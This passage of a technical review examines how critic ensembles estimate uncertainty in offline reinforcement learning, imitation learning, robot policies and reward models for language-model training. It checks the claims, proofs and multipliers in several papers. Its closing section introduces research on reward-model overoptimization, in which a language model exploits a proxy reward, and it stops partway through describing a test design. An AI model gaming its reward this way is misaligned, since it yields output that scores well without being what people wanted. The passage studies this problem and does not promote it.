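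### How many critics SAC-N needs

SAC-N uses the minimum of N critics in both the training target and the policy's objective, so the number of critics sets the width multiplier. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* compares it with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, which differs only in using two critics. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Across 18 datasets from three simulated robots, Soft Actor-Critic averaged 16.2 and SAC-N averaged 84.5.

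The number of critics behind these scores ranged from 10 to 500. The table gives the multiplier c(N) from the expected-minimum formula for each number N. The last column gives the chance that a lower bound with this multiplier would be too high if the width were the true standard deviation of a Gaussian error.

| Robot and datasets | Critics | Implied multiplier | Ideal failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
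| HalfCheetah, all six | 10 | 1.54 | 6.2% |
| Walker2d, all except expert | 20 | 1.87 | 3.1% |
| Walker2d, expert | 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% |
| Hopper, medium-expert and two replay datasets | 200 | 2.75 | 0.3% |
| Hopper, random, medium and expert | 500 | 3.04 | 0.12% |

Taken literally, the cheetah's lower bound may fail in one case out of 16, and the hopper's in only one out of about 840.

Part of this contrast comes from the search. The options were 5, 10 and 20 critics for the cheetah but 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 for the hopper, and the number was kept similar across each robot's datasets where possible. A separate sweep from 2 to 1,000 critics gives a fairer comparison, because it was used to find the smallest ensemble that roughly matched the reported score. In that sweep, the hopper needed 5 critics or fewer on the replay datasets, which record what a policy did while it was still learning,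 and 200 to 500 on its other datasets.

The threshold can be sharp. On the medium hopper data, the score rose from 7.3 with 50 critics to 100.3 with 500, although the implied multiplier rose only from 2.25 to 3.04. More caution doesn't always improve the score. On the cheetah's full-replay data, it was 86.8 with two critics and 84.5 with ten.

### What a tuned multiplier means

The hopper results suggest that the spread of an ensemble is not a reliable standard deviation of its error. If it were, β = 2 would give about 95% coverage on every task with Gaussian errors. But the multiplier needed is about 1.2 for the replay data and about 3.0 for the medium data, even though the robot, the reward and the networks are the same.

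SAC-N puts the minimum into every target, so the penalty also accumulates and one can't read its predictions as the lower ends of 94% and 99.9% intervals.

This argument isn't conclusive, because the best multiplier for control may differ from the one that gives the right coverage. *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning* (Wang, Lin and Zhang, 2023) analyses an agent that takes the minimum over several critics for each action and picks the action with the highest minimum. Taking the minimum lowers the estimate, but choosing the best action raises it, so the estimate depends on the number of actions.

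Suppose every action has the same true value, and each critic's error is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. With two critics, the chosen estimate is on average 0.07 too low when there are two actions and 0.46 too high when there are ten. The errors and the spread of the critics are the same in both cases, but the agent with ten actions needs a larger penalty. Different tasks can therefore need different multipliers even if the widths are equally good.

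The right amount of caution can also change during training. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a minimum over fewer than four critics is sure to overestimate and a minimum over more than nine is sure to underestimate, but these limits shift as the critics' errors grow or shrink. Their algorithm, AdaEQ, therefore compares predictions with actual returns along a test trajectory and adjusts how many critics enter the minimum. The adjustment aims for zero average error, so this comparison too tests bias rather than coverage.

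The number of actions can't explain the hopper results, because all the hopper datasets use the same robot. A likelier explanation is that the ratio of error to spread differs between datasets. Replay data contain more varied actions, so the critics' errors may be smaller on the actions the new policy takes. The experiment didn't measure those errors, so this explanation is a guess.

For control on the benchmark itself, I think a width that ranks actions sensibly may be enough if one can tune the multiplier by trying policies in a simulator. SAC-N scored 100.3 on hopper with medium data, which came from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and that score doesn't depend on how one interprets the lower bound.

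It is harder to apply in a hospital or a factory, where nobody can run dozens of candidate policies to find the right multiplier and a value tuned on one dataset may fail on the next.

### Uncertainty or regularisation

The large ensembles' returns might come from well-placed uncertainty estimates, or simply from a strong penalty that keeps the policy near its data. The same paper's second algorithm, EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), provides some evidence on this.

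EDAC addresses the reason why SAC-N needs so many critics. Suppose the critics agree on an action a from the dataset and are roughly linear near it. If the policy moves a distance k from a in the direction of a unit vector u, the variance of their predictions is about

k² · uᵀVu,

where V is the covariance matrix of the critics' gradients with respect to the action. If the gradients nearly all point the same way, there is a direction in which the critics hardly disagree, however far the policy moves. For example, take gradients of length 1, the hopper's three action dimensions, and a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between every two critics. The paper's bound then puts the standard deviation in the weakest direction at no more than 0.1k. If the gradients pointed equally in all directions, it would be 0.58k.

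EDAC adds the average similarity of the critics' gradients to their loss, weighted by η. With this change, the hopper task needed fewer than 50 critics instead of between 200 and 500, and the average score over the 18 datasets was 85.2, about the same as SAC-N's. The scores differed more on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, in which a simulated hand aligns a pen. SAC-N scored 9.5, behavioural cloning 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

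*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes this diversity as empirically improving uncertainty estimation. But the EDAC experiments measured returns and the critics' spread, not whether the spread matched the critics' errors. The width also depends on the weight η. With 50 critics on the hopper's medium-replay data, raising η from 1 to 5 lowered the score from 101.0 to 20.6. On the medium data, lowering η from 1 to 0 reduced the score from 101.6 to 7.3.

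A further experiment shows that a large spread alone isn't enough. On the expert data for the walker, the paper replaced EDAC's term with one that directly rewards variance between the critics' predictions:

| Diversity term | Spread on dataset actions | Spread on random actions | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of predictions, strongest setting | 10.6 | 15.1 | 368 |
| Similarity of gradients (EDAC) | 1.2 | 10.5 | 5,236 |

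The variance term made the critics disagree more on both familiar and unfamiliar actions, but EDAC produced a much larger contrast between the two. This supports the view that widths have to rank unfamiliar actions above familiar ones but don't have to be correctly scaled.

Comparisons with two-critic methods test the other explanation. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the predictions for actions that the policy favours and raises them for actions in the dataset, without using the critics' disagreement to decide how much. In the paper's own runs, CQL with two critics averaged 73.7, which is about 84% of the improvement that SAC-N made over ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. Increasing the number of critics from 2 to 100 lowered CQL's score on the medium data for all three robots, including a drop from 61.9 to 43.7 on the hopper.

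The remaining gap between CQL and the ensembles could reflect better uncertainty estimates. SAC-N and EDAC also chose actions from a wider range than CQL did, so they weren't just staying close to the data. But CQL is only one regulariser, and a stronger one might close the gap. ReBRAC, a later method with two critics, penalises actions that differ from the dataset's, both in the policy's objective and in the critics' targets. If such a method matches a large ensemble on a task, a high return there doesn't require an informative width. If it falls short, the ensemble's width is probably useful on that task, but its coverage is still unknown.

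### Setting the multiplier during training

In *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024) try to learn β from the critic's errors instead of tuning it by return, for agents that keep collecting data. If the mean prediction Q̄ falls short of the true value by U, the lower bound Q̄ − βw falls short by U + βw. With w = 1, β = 3 removes the error when the critics overestimate by 3, but any positive β increases it when they underestimate by 3.

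A cautious critic can therefore reach the true values everywhere only if the critics stop disagreeing or β falls to zero. Nauman and colleagues found that the disagreement didn't vanish on the benchmarks they used, and that a cautious agent did best on a simulated humanoid and an optimistic one on a hopper. SAC-N, learning from fixed data in a different benchmark, also needed its largest multipliers on a hopper. So the best sign of β can depend on whether the agent is able to correct its mistakes.

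Their algorithm, Validation Pessimism Learning, works as follows:

1. Put each new transition into a small validation buffer with a fixed probability, and otherwise into the training buffer.
2. Train the critics and the policy only on the training buffer.
3. On the validation buffer, compare the critic's prediction with the target r + γ(Q̄ − βw), where Q̄ and w are the mean and width at the next state.
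4. Adjust β to reduce the squared difference.

Adjusting β using held-out data gave lower approximation error and better returns than the other methods tested, across 20 tasks with ten runs each. Holding out data leaves the agent less experience to learn from, but this loss shrank as training went on.

The validation buffer guards against overfitting to particular transitions, but it can't reveal every error, because the critic computes both of the values being compared. Once bootstrapping has passed an overestimate back to the current state, the two values agree and the algorithm doesn't increase β. Even if this criterion chose β perfectly, it would only make the target correct on average. If the remaining errors were symmetric around zero, the lower bound would be too high about half the time. A β that removes bias is therefore usually too small for a reliable lower bound.

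Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, return to fixed multipliers. They keep the minimum of the critics in the target and also subtract α times the critics' standard deviation. With two critics and half their gap as the width, this equals the mean minus (1 + α) widths. They added this to TD3+BC, an offline method that penalises the policy for departing from the data, and tried α values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The best value was 1 on random data (an average gain of 11.8%), 0.1 on medium data (4.3%) and 0.5 on expert data (6.5%).

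They recommend a larger α for noisier data, but the order of the medium and expert results doesn't fit that rule. On the random data, α = 0.2 also gained 11.5%, almost as much as α = 1. On the walker's expert data, the score was 112.2 without the penalty and between 112.1 and 112.2 with it, so the width made practically no difference.

Some of the gains for agents that collect their own data may come from a few failed baseline runs. On the cheetah, plain TD3 averaged 9,600 with a standard deviation of 5,700, while α = 0.1 averaged 12,500 with a standard deviation of 361. Four runs near 12,000 and one near zero would produce roughly plain TD3's figures. Preventing such a failure is valuable, but with five runs per setting it is hard to tell whether α = 0.1 prevented one or none occurred by chance.

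Soffair and Katz also report that their penalty reduces the disagreement between critics, and regard this as support for their account of how the method works. They don't compare the predictions with true values, so the errors may not have fallen along with the disagreement. If the error stayed at 3 while the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1, an interval extending two standard deviations on each side of the prediction would go from containing the true value to missing it.

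### When the form of the width makes little difference

In a recent case from exploration, a substantial change to the formula barely affected returns. *DF-ExpEnse* (Luo, Sun and Song, 2026) fine-tunes robot policies first trained on demonstrations. At each step the policy proposes three actions, one of them from its original version. Each action's score is the minimum of ten critics' estimates plus 0.5 times their standard deviation, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

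For a single robot, this score is still below the critics' mean. With ten critics, the minimum has an implied multiplier of 1.54, so adding 0.5 standard deviations leaves the score about 1.04 standard deviations below the mean. Replacing the minimum with the mean would turn the score into an upper bound, 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Luo and colleagues made this replacement on four tasks, with three runs each, and found no substantial difference.

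The default setup has four robots that share information, which makes the results harder to interpret. The method standardises the value estimates and the widths separately across all the robots' candidate actions before adding them. Whether a larger width effectively raises or lowers an action's score therefore depends on how much each quantity varies, and it may have raised the score in both versions. The widths may also have rarely changed the choice among three candidates.

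Removing the width term reduced performance, but so did removing the candidate action that the original policy proposed. An agent that used only the critics' minimum improved greatly when given that candidate, though it still didn't match the full method on every task. The critics' disagreement thus seems to help, but much of the benefit comes from keeping the proposed actions varied.

Two critics did much worse than ten on a task in which a robot arm moves a can, while five did about as well as ten. More critics give a steadier width, but they also lower the minimum that enters the training targets, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. On the walker, the baseline without the exploration method seemed to collapse with ten critics but worked with two.

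These returns also can't tell us whether the widths have the right scale, because standardising across the robots cancels any constant factor in them.

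## Imitation learning with uncertain critics

The robots in the *DF-ExpEnse* experiments first learned from demonstrations, but their critics then trained on a known reward. When an imitation algorithm has to infer the cost from demonstrations, its critics predict the inferred cost instead.

### A cost that is itself learned

Many of these algorithms lower the cost of what the expert does and raise the cost of what the learner does. In the tabular algorithm of Viel and colleagues, the update is

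c ← c − α · ( d_E − d_π ),

where d_E is the share of the expert's visits that go to each state-action pair, d_π is an estimate of the same share for the learner, and α is a step size. If the expert spends 20% of its time on a pair and the learner spends 5%, α = 1 lowers that pair's cost by 0.15. Once the learner visits the pair as often as the expert does, the cost stops falling.

The critics therefore have to predict a changing quantity. Suppose γ is 0.99 and all the critics correctly predict a total cost of 50. If an update then raises the cost of every step by 0.1, the correct total becomes 60. Until the critics adjust, their predictions are all 10 too low, but they disagree no more than before. Because all the critics share this error, the ensemble's width can't reflect it.

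The demonstrations also cover only the states on the expert's path. CSIL, one of the methods that Viel and colleagues extend, fixes the cost before reinforcement learning starts, so the cost doesn't move during training. It clones the expert's behaviour and sets the cost of an action to −log p, where p is the probability the clone gives the action. An action with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. But in a state that the expert never visited, the clone might well give a harmful action a probability of 0.5. All the critics train on this cost, so their estimates could agree closely on a low cost for the harmful action.

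### How SOAR combines its critics

SOAR adds several critics and an optimistic way of combining them to imitation algorithms built on Soft Actor-Critic. Viel and colleagues prove a guarantee for a tabular version, which repeats these steps for K rounds:

1. Run the current policy for a random number of steps, about 1/(1 − γ) on average.
2. Deal out the visits to each state-action pair among L datasets in rotation.
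3. Update the cost.
4. In each dataset, estimate the probability of every next state as the number of times it followed the pair, divided by the number of visits plus 2.
5. Use each of the L estimates to predict the cost after the next step, and combine the L predictions into one optimistic value Q.
6. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−ηQ), where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

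The extra 2 in step 4 makes every estimate slightly optimistic. With eight visits, the estimated probabilities sum to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 counts as a future with zero cost.

Step 5 has two possible rules. The first takes the minimum of the L predictions. The second takes their mean, subtracts the square root of the summed squared deviations, and replaces any negative result with zero. Samuelson's inequality, which limits how far one number can lie from the mean of its sample, implies that the second rule never gives a higher value than the first, so the second rule is optimistic whenever the minimum is.

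The theorem limits how much worse the learned policy can perform than the expert's. The limit is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as 1/√K, and the second shrinks as one over the square root of the number of expert trajectories. More practice reduces only the first term, so it can't make up for too few demonstrations. According to the paper, these rates are the best possible for learning from states alone, apart from logarithmic factors.

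However, the terms in the theorem's bound are large, even without the constants and logarithms it leaves out. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 (the theorem's failure probability is 5δ), the first term falls to 1 only after about 10¹⁴ rounds, and the second only with more than a billion expert trajectories. For comparison, no policy in this environment can have a cost above 10.

### How many estimators the proof needs

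The guarantee depends on at least one of the L predictions being too low. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each estimate has at least a 1/4 chance of not exceeding the true probability of a given next state.
2. The proof treats environments in which every action has only two possible next states, and puts the chance that an estimate is low for both at 1/16 or more.
3. All L estimates then fail to be optimistic with a probability of at most (15/16)ᴸ.
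4. This has to be small enough for every state-action pair in every round.

The required number is

L = 36 · log( |S||A|K / δ ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 80 million, its logarithm is 18.2, and L is about 655. If an action could lead to any of the 100 states, the proof would first break each step into a series of two-way choices. That can raise the number of states to 10,000 and L to about 821.

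The factor of 36 is larger than necessary, since the bound (15/16)ᴸ requires a factor of only 15.5, or 282 estimators in the first example. The second step also has a gap, because it multiplies two probabilities of 1/4 as if the estimates for the two next states were independent. The estimates come from the same visits, so when one next state turns up too rarely, the other turns up too often. If the two states are equally likely and an estimator has 10,000 visits, the chance that its estimates are low for both is about 2.4%, well under 1/16.

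A small change repairs the argument. A prediction is optimistic whenever it underestimates the probability of the costlier next state, which happens with probability at least 1/4. About 66 estimators, a tenth of the ensemble, would then be enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold in the example.

With 655 estimators, each visit to a pair would also go to only one of them, so until the learner had visited the pair 655 times, at least one estimator would have no data for it and would predict no future cost. Both rules would then return only the cost of the current step. In the example with γ = 0.9, 10,000 rounds produce about 100,000 steps, an average of 250 visits for each of the 400 pairs. For a typical pair, the bound would therefore hold throughout the run only because it stayed at its lowest possible value.

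### What changes in the neural version

In the neural version, Viel and colleagues use four estimators (L = 4). Even the repaired argument guarantees only a 68% chance that at least one of four independent estimators is optimistic at a single pair, while the theorem requires optimism at all pairs in all rounds.

The neural rule for combining critics is also weaker than the tabular rule. Both subtract a width from the critics' mean prediction. The tabular width is the square root of the summed squared deviations, while the neural width is the ordinary standard deviation, which averages the squares before taking the root. Suppose five critics predict costs of 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12. The mean is 10 and the squared deviations sum to 8. The tabular rule subtracts 2.8 and gives 7.2, which is below the lowest prediction, while the neural rule subtracts 1.3 and gives 8.7, which is above it. If the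 true cost were 7.5, only the tabular estimate would be optimistic.

With L critics, the two widths differ by a factor of √L, which is 2 for four critics and almost 26 for 655. For four independent Gaussian predictions with a standard deviation of σ, the neural rule is on average 0.80σ below the mean, the minimum 1.03σ and the tabular rule 1.60σ. The proof covers the minimum and the tabular rule, but the experiments use the neural rule.

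In the tabular algorithm, each optimistic value feeds into the next update, so optimism about later steps carries back to earlier ones. The neural version instead subtracts the width only in the policy's objective. Its critics' targets lean pessimistic, because each of the four critics is a pair of networks and its target uses the higher of the pair's two predicted costs.

If the predictions in a pair had independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the higher one would be 0.56σ too high on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, bootstrapping could increase this bias to about 56σ, while the policy's objective subtracts the width only once. A real critic's bias would probably be much smaller, since the higher prediction is used to offset the policy's preference for actions whose cost the critic underestimates. So the final estimate may still be optimistic, but the construction doesn't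 guarantee it.

In the neural version, each critic has its own data and its own target. This helps because disagreement between critics about later states can propagate to earlier ones, as in MSG.

### Clipping the width

The neural version also caps the width. Without the cap, the critics' standard deviation diverged during training. Viel and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy visits state-action pairs with extreme predictions more often, these pairs fill the stored data, and the next updates increase the critics' disagreement. An exploration width should do the opposite, as in the tabular analysis, where more visits to a pair reduce the error of its estimates and the bonus for visiting it fades.

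They tuned the limit by grid search for every combination of algorithm and task:

| Algorithm | Expert trajectories | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML-IRL, states only | 16 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 5 |
| ML-IRL, states only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| RKL, states only | 16 | 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| RKL, states only | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| CSIL, states and actions | 16 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
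| CSIL, states and actions | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ML-IRL, states and actions | 16 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| ML-IRL, states and actions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

ML-IRL adjusts its cost by comparing expert and learner trajectories, and RKL uses a discriminator to estimate how much more often the expert visits a state than the learner does. On the hopper, the best limit for the states-only version of ML-IRL was 50 with 16 expert trajectories and 0.1 with one. Some of this difference is probably noise, because returns on the hopper and the walker hardly depended on the limit. Returns depended on it more on the ant, a four-legged robot, and on the humanoid.

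A low limit can remove the optimism. Wherever the critics' standard deviation exceeds the limit, the algorithm subtracts the same constant from every action's value, which doesn't change the policy's preferences. With CSIL on the humanoid, the limit was 0.1. If the critics usually disagreed by more than that, the policy followed the average of four critics, and any improvement came from the averaging.

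### The claim of half the episodes

Viel and colleagues tested SOAR with these algorithms on the four robots in the table, mostly with 16 expert trajectories and five runs per setting. The versions with SOAR consistently did better than both the originals and OPT-AIL, a recent method with more complicated exploration. The gains were clearest on the ant and the humanoid. The results were similar with a single expert trajectory.

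According to the paper, SOAR reaches the best performance of the original algorithms in about half the episodes. Whether this saves experience depends on what counts as an episode. In the general description, the algorithm collects one trajectory per round, but in the detailed listing for neural networks it collects one for each of the four critics. If an episode in the learning curves is a single trajectory, SOAR needs about half as many trajectories as the original algorithms, but if it is a round of four, SOAR needs about twice as many.

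Returns on the ant task rose with the number of critics up to four, but were lower with ten critics than with four. Each setting was run only three times, so the difference may be due to chance. Even so, the result does not support the idea that the neural version works for the reason given in the proof, which requires many more estimators.

The experiments compare SOAR with algorithms with one pair of networks, so they don't separate the effect of optimism from the effect of a steadier average. A version with four critics and a limit of zero would do that. Viel and colleagues report returns but not coverage, which would be fairly easy to measure here. One could freeze the policy and the cost network, run the policy many times in the simulator, add up the learned costs, and count how often the total lies above the optimistic estimate. This would test the critics only against the inferred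 cost.

### Deciding when to follow a demonstration

Demonstrations can also help an agent that has a true reward but rarely receives it. A robot rewarded only for stacking two blocks will hardly ever stack them by chance. The agent then has to decide when to copy the demonstrator, who may be worse than its own policy in some states.

An older method, the Q-filter, copies a demonstrated action only if the critic rates it above the policy's own action. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* replaces this yes-or-no decision with a weight between 0 and 1. Its method, SPReD, has ten critics rate both actions. The first of its two versions, SPReD-P, treats each set of ratings as Gaussian and uses the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

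p = Φ( ( Q̄_d − Q̄_π ) / √( σ_d² + σ_π² ) ).

Here Q̄_d and σ_d are the mean and standard deviation for the demonstrated action, Q̄_π and σ_π are those for the policy's action, and Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The policy's training loss includes p times the squared distance between the two actions.

The second version, SPReD-E, sets the copying strength to exp(A/b) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1, where A is the difference between the means and b is proportional to the interquartile range of the ratings. It ignores a demonstration that the critics rate below the policy, and copies at full strength once A reaches 0.69b. When the widths are very large, SPReD-P copies every demonstration at half strength, while SPReD-E stops copying.

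The formula for p treats the two sets of ratings as independent, although the same critics produce both. Suppose five critics rate the demonstrated action at 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the policy's action at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Every critic prefers the demonstrated action by 1. The formula uses only the two means, 11 and 10, and the two variances, both 2, so p = Φ(0.5), or 0.69. The standard deviation of the five differences is zero, so using it instead would give a weight of 1.

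An error that affects both actions equally cancels out of the comparison, so SPReD is less vulnerable to such errors than an interval for either action would be. But the policy tends to choose actions that the critics overestimate, so the errors may well differ. Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 10 and the critics estimate it correctly, but the policy's action is worth 8 and they estimate it at 11. If both standard deviations are 0.5, p is 0.08, and the agent hardly copies the better action. The agent can act in the world, so it will at least try its own action and collect data that may correct the mistake.

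Widths on the wrong scale are less of a problem for SPReD-P than for a cautious agent. If all the widths shrink towards zero, p approaches 0 or 1, and SPReD-P becomes the Q-filter, losing only its smooth weights.

The paper also states that smooth weights always give policy gradients with less variance than yes-or-no decisions. That is true if the filter accepts each demonstration at random with probability p. But the Q-filter uses a fixed rule. If it rejects every demonstration in a batch, the gradient from those demonstrations is zero and has no variance, while smooth weights of around 0.4 would produce some variance.

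The table shows average success rates over five runs, after 10 million steps for the stacking tasks and 1 million for the others.

| Task | Q-filter | Q-filter with ten critics | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push an object | 0.792 | 0.880 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Pick and place | 0.608 | 0.688 | 0.832 | 0.888 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.840 | 0.920 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.248 | 0.384 |
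| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 0.208 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 0.288 |

The paper's headline 14-fold improvement on stacking two blocks compares SPReD-E with RLPD, another way of using demonstrations, which scored 0.064. The Q-filter with ten critics is a more informative comparison because it has as many critics as SPReD-E but ignores their disagreement. SPReD-E scored about six times as high as this Q-filter on the same task. On one other task, turning a block in the robot hand, the Q-filter with ten critics scored slightly higher, 0.856 to SPReD-E's 0.832.

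These results are good evidence for smooth, uncertainty-based weights on the stacking tasks. However, the comparison changes both the smoothness of the weights and whether they use the critics' disagreement. A smooth weight with a constant b would also avoid abrupt decisions, without using that disagreement.

In the paper's comparison with dropout, the ensemble scored 0.832, the same as SPReD-P on pick and place. Dropout scored 0.600. If it ran on the same task, its weights did no better than the plain Q-filter, which uses no widths and scored 0.608. Widths that don't reliably shrink with more data, as in the constructed cases for dropout, could easily cause this. But these success rates don't measure how often an interval contained an action's true value, and a roughly Gaussian set of ratings, which the paper describes as plausible, could still centre on the wrong value.

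### Confidence in a mentor

Some earlier work based this kind of decision on counts instead of critics. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003), a learner watches a mentor move from state to state but can't see the mentor's actions. The learner knows its own reward function, so it doesn't need to share the mentor's goals. It uses the mentor's moves to improve its model of the environment and its estimates of each state's value.

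A few lucky moves by the mentor could mislead the learner, so Price and Boutilier add a test of confidence in the model. The learner counts how often each transition occurs and adds a prior count. Together, these counts define a probability distribution over the true transition probabilities. The spread of this distribution gives a width, which shrinks as the counts grow.

For example, suppose the test uses a margin of five standard deviations, reaching a goal is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0, with a prior count of 1 for each. The learner has tried its own best action 98 times and reached the goal 59 times, so its estimate for that action is 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.49. It has seen the mentor make a different move twice and reach the goal both times, so its estimate for that move is 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.94. Five standard deviations below the mean, the mentor's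 move is at −2.2 and the learner's own action is at 3.6, so a cautious learner does not follow the mentor yet. After seeing the mentor reach the goal in 89 of 98 attempts, its lower bound for the mentor's move would be 7.5, and it would choose that move.

By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 96% of any distribution lies within five standard deviations of its mean. Here the standard deviation comes from a probability model of the data, so the interval has a meaningful scale if the prior is reasonable and the values of the next states are known. The model also links the interval's width to the number of observations, a link that critic ensembles lack.

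However, the interval is for the mentor's transitions, which the learner may not be able to reproduce. If the mentor can jump over a ditch and the learner can't, a thousand observed jumps make the interval very narrow but still wrong for the learner. More demonstrations only make this kind of distribution shift harder to notice. Price and Boutilier therefore add a feasibility test, which compares the mentor's abilities with the learner's, and a search for a short detour when the learner can't follow the mentor exactly.

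### Asking the expert for help

When the expert is still available, an uncertain learner can request the expert's help. DAgger, from 2011, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches, which addresses the lack of data on states the expert didn't visit but can take a lot of the expert's time. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, therefore requests help only when an ensemble of policies disagrees about which action to take, or when a critic predicts that the robot is unlikely to finish the task.

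Policy disagreement and critic disagreement are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot can pass a box on the left or on the right, and both ways work. One policy trained on the demonstrations goes left and another goes right, so policy disagreement is high, but the critics could all estimate a 90% chance of success for either action. In another case, all the policies reach for the same handle, but the critics' estimates of the chance of lifting the box range from 20% to 90% because no demonstration involved such a heavy one. A threshold on policy disagreement would trigger a request in the first case and miss the second.

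### Disagreement between robot policies

Policy disagreement is attractive again because large robot policies usually learn by imitation and have no critic. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, study policies that use flow matching to generate movements from camera images and an instruction. Such a policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in small steps, following the velocity that a network outputs at each step.

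Their score compares the velocities v₁ and v₂ of two policies along the path x_s that one of them follows:

score = (1/N) Σ [ s/(1 − s) ] · ‖ v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s) ‖².

The formula approximates the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions. In it, s runs from 0 towards 1 in N steps, and the full method averages over different starting noise and over both policies' paths. The paper uses ten steps, and the last, at s = 0.9, has almost half of the total weight.

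Comparing velocities avoids one problem with comparing actions directly. Two identical policies that each go left half the time and right half the time will often generate different actions, but their velocities are the same, so the score is zero. If one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, the score is large, even though both may succeed.

Römer and colleagues measured how well the score ranks ten long simulated tasks by difficulty. For three large policies, the Spearman correlation between a task's average score and its failure rate was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44. A score based on comparing the generated actions had correlations of 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12. This test measures ranking, like those by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, although Römer and colleagues call it calibration. The score can't be read as a success rate, so a robot with a score of 3 might succeed in 20% or 80% of its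 attempts. Coverage can't be measured either, because the method gives no interval for the success rate.

The ranking was still useful. Using the score to choose which demonstrations to collect for three tasks on a real robot gave an average success rate of 47% after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The score was also used to detect failures while the robot was working. It raised no alarm on 81% of successes, and its balanced accuracy, the average of that share and the share of failures it caught, was 72%. If both figures come from the same runs, it caught about 63% of failures.

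The alarm's thresholds came from 10 or 20 successful runs per task. These runs can show how high the score gets when the robot succeeds, but not how low it may be when the robot is about to fail.

The two policies in the ensemble are also similar. Training a large policy from scratch several times would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pre-trained policy twice, on the same data in a different order. Both copies keep any pre-training mistake that fine-tuning doesn't correct. Using four policies instead of two raised the balanced accuracy on the real robot from 73% to 78%, but the extra policies come from the same pre-trained policy. Römer and colleagues warn that some tasks may look simple in the first camera image and turn out to be hard, for instance because of complex contact between objects. Both policies could then choose nearly the same movement, which would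 give a low score, and fail.

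## Reward models and critics in language-model training

Ensembles in language-model training have the same weakness as these robot policies, because their members usually start from the same pre-trained model. Most of these ensembles are made up of reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

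### Two kinds of value predictor

A reward model counts as a critic if one treats a whole response as a single action. The prompt is the state, the episode ends after that action, and the return is the reward for the response. The reward model's score is therefore a predicted return. The true value doesn't depend on later behaviour, and the training labels don't contain the reward model's own predictions, so there is no bootstrapping. But as the language model learns, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like its own training data.

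The scores also have no fixed zero. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of these probabilities. Two reward models could therefore agree on every comparison but differ by 5 on both responses, which gives a meaningless width of 2.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores' sum towards zero.

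Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, also trains a token-level critic. The critic takes the prompt and the tokens (pieces of words) written so far as its state, and predicts the final reward if the current policy finishes the response. If that reward comes from a reward model, even a perfect critic predicts only the reward model's score, much as the critics in imitation learning predict only the inferred cost.

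Token-level critics have predicted measured values poorly. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of each step in a chain of reasoning by averaging the returns of 256 continuations from that step. The share of PPO's predictions within 0.05 of this estimate rose to only 65% during training. Because of sampling noise, even a perfect critic would reach only about 89% where the chance of success is one half, if each continuation either succeeds or fails. The PPO critic's accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps stayed near chance for most of training. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also compares PPO critics with sampled values, and finds that the critics' predictions degenerate to a simplistic baseline.

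Partly for this reason, many practitioners have dropped the critic, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). Others train several small critics. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) excludes from the policy update any state on which its small critics strongly agree, to reduce overfitting to low-quality samples. Most work on uncertainty in RLHF, however, concerns the reward model.

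### A larger model in place of the truth

No simulator can supply the true score of a response, and asking people about thousands of responses is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore introduced a design in which a large "gold" reward model plays the part of the human judges. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used it to test ensembles:

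1. A language model writes two responses to each of 46,000 prompts.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters scores both, and these scores decide which response counts as preferred. In some experiments, a quarter of the labels are then flipped to imitate disagreement between people.
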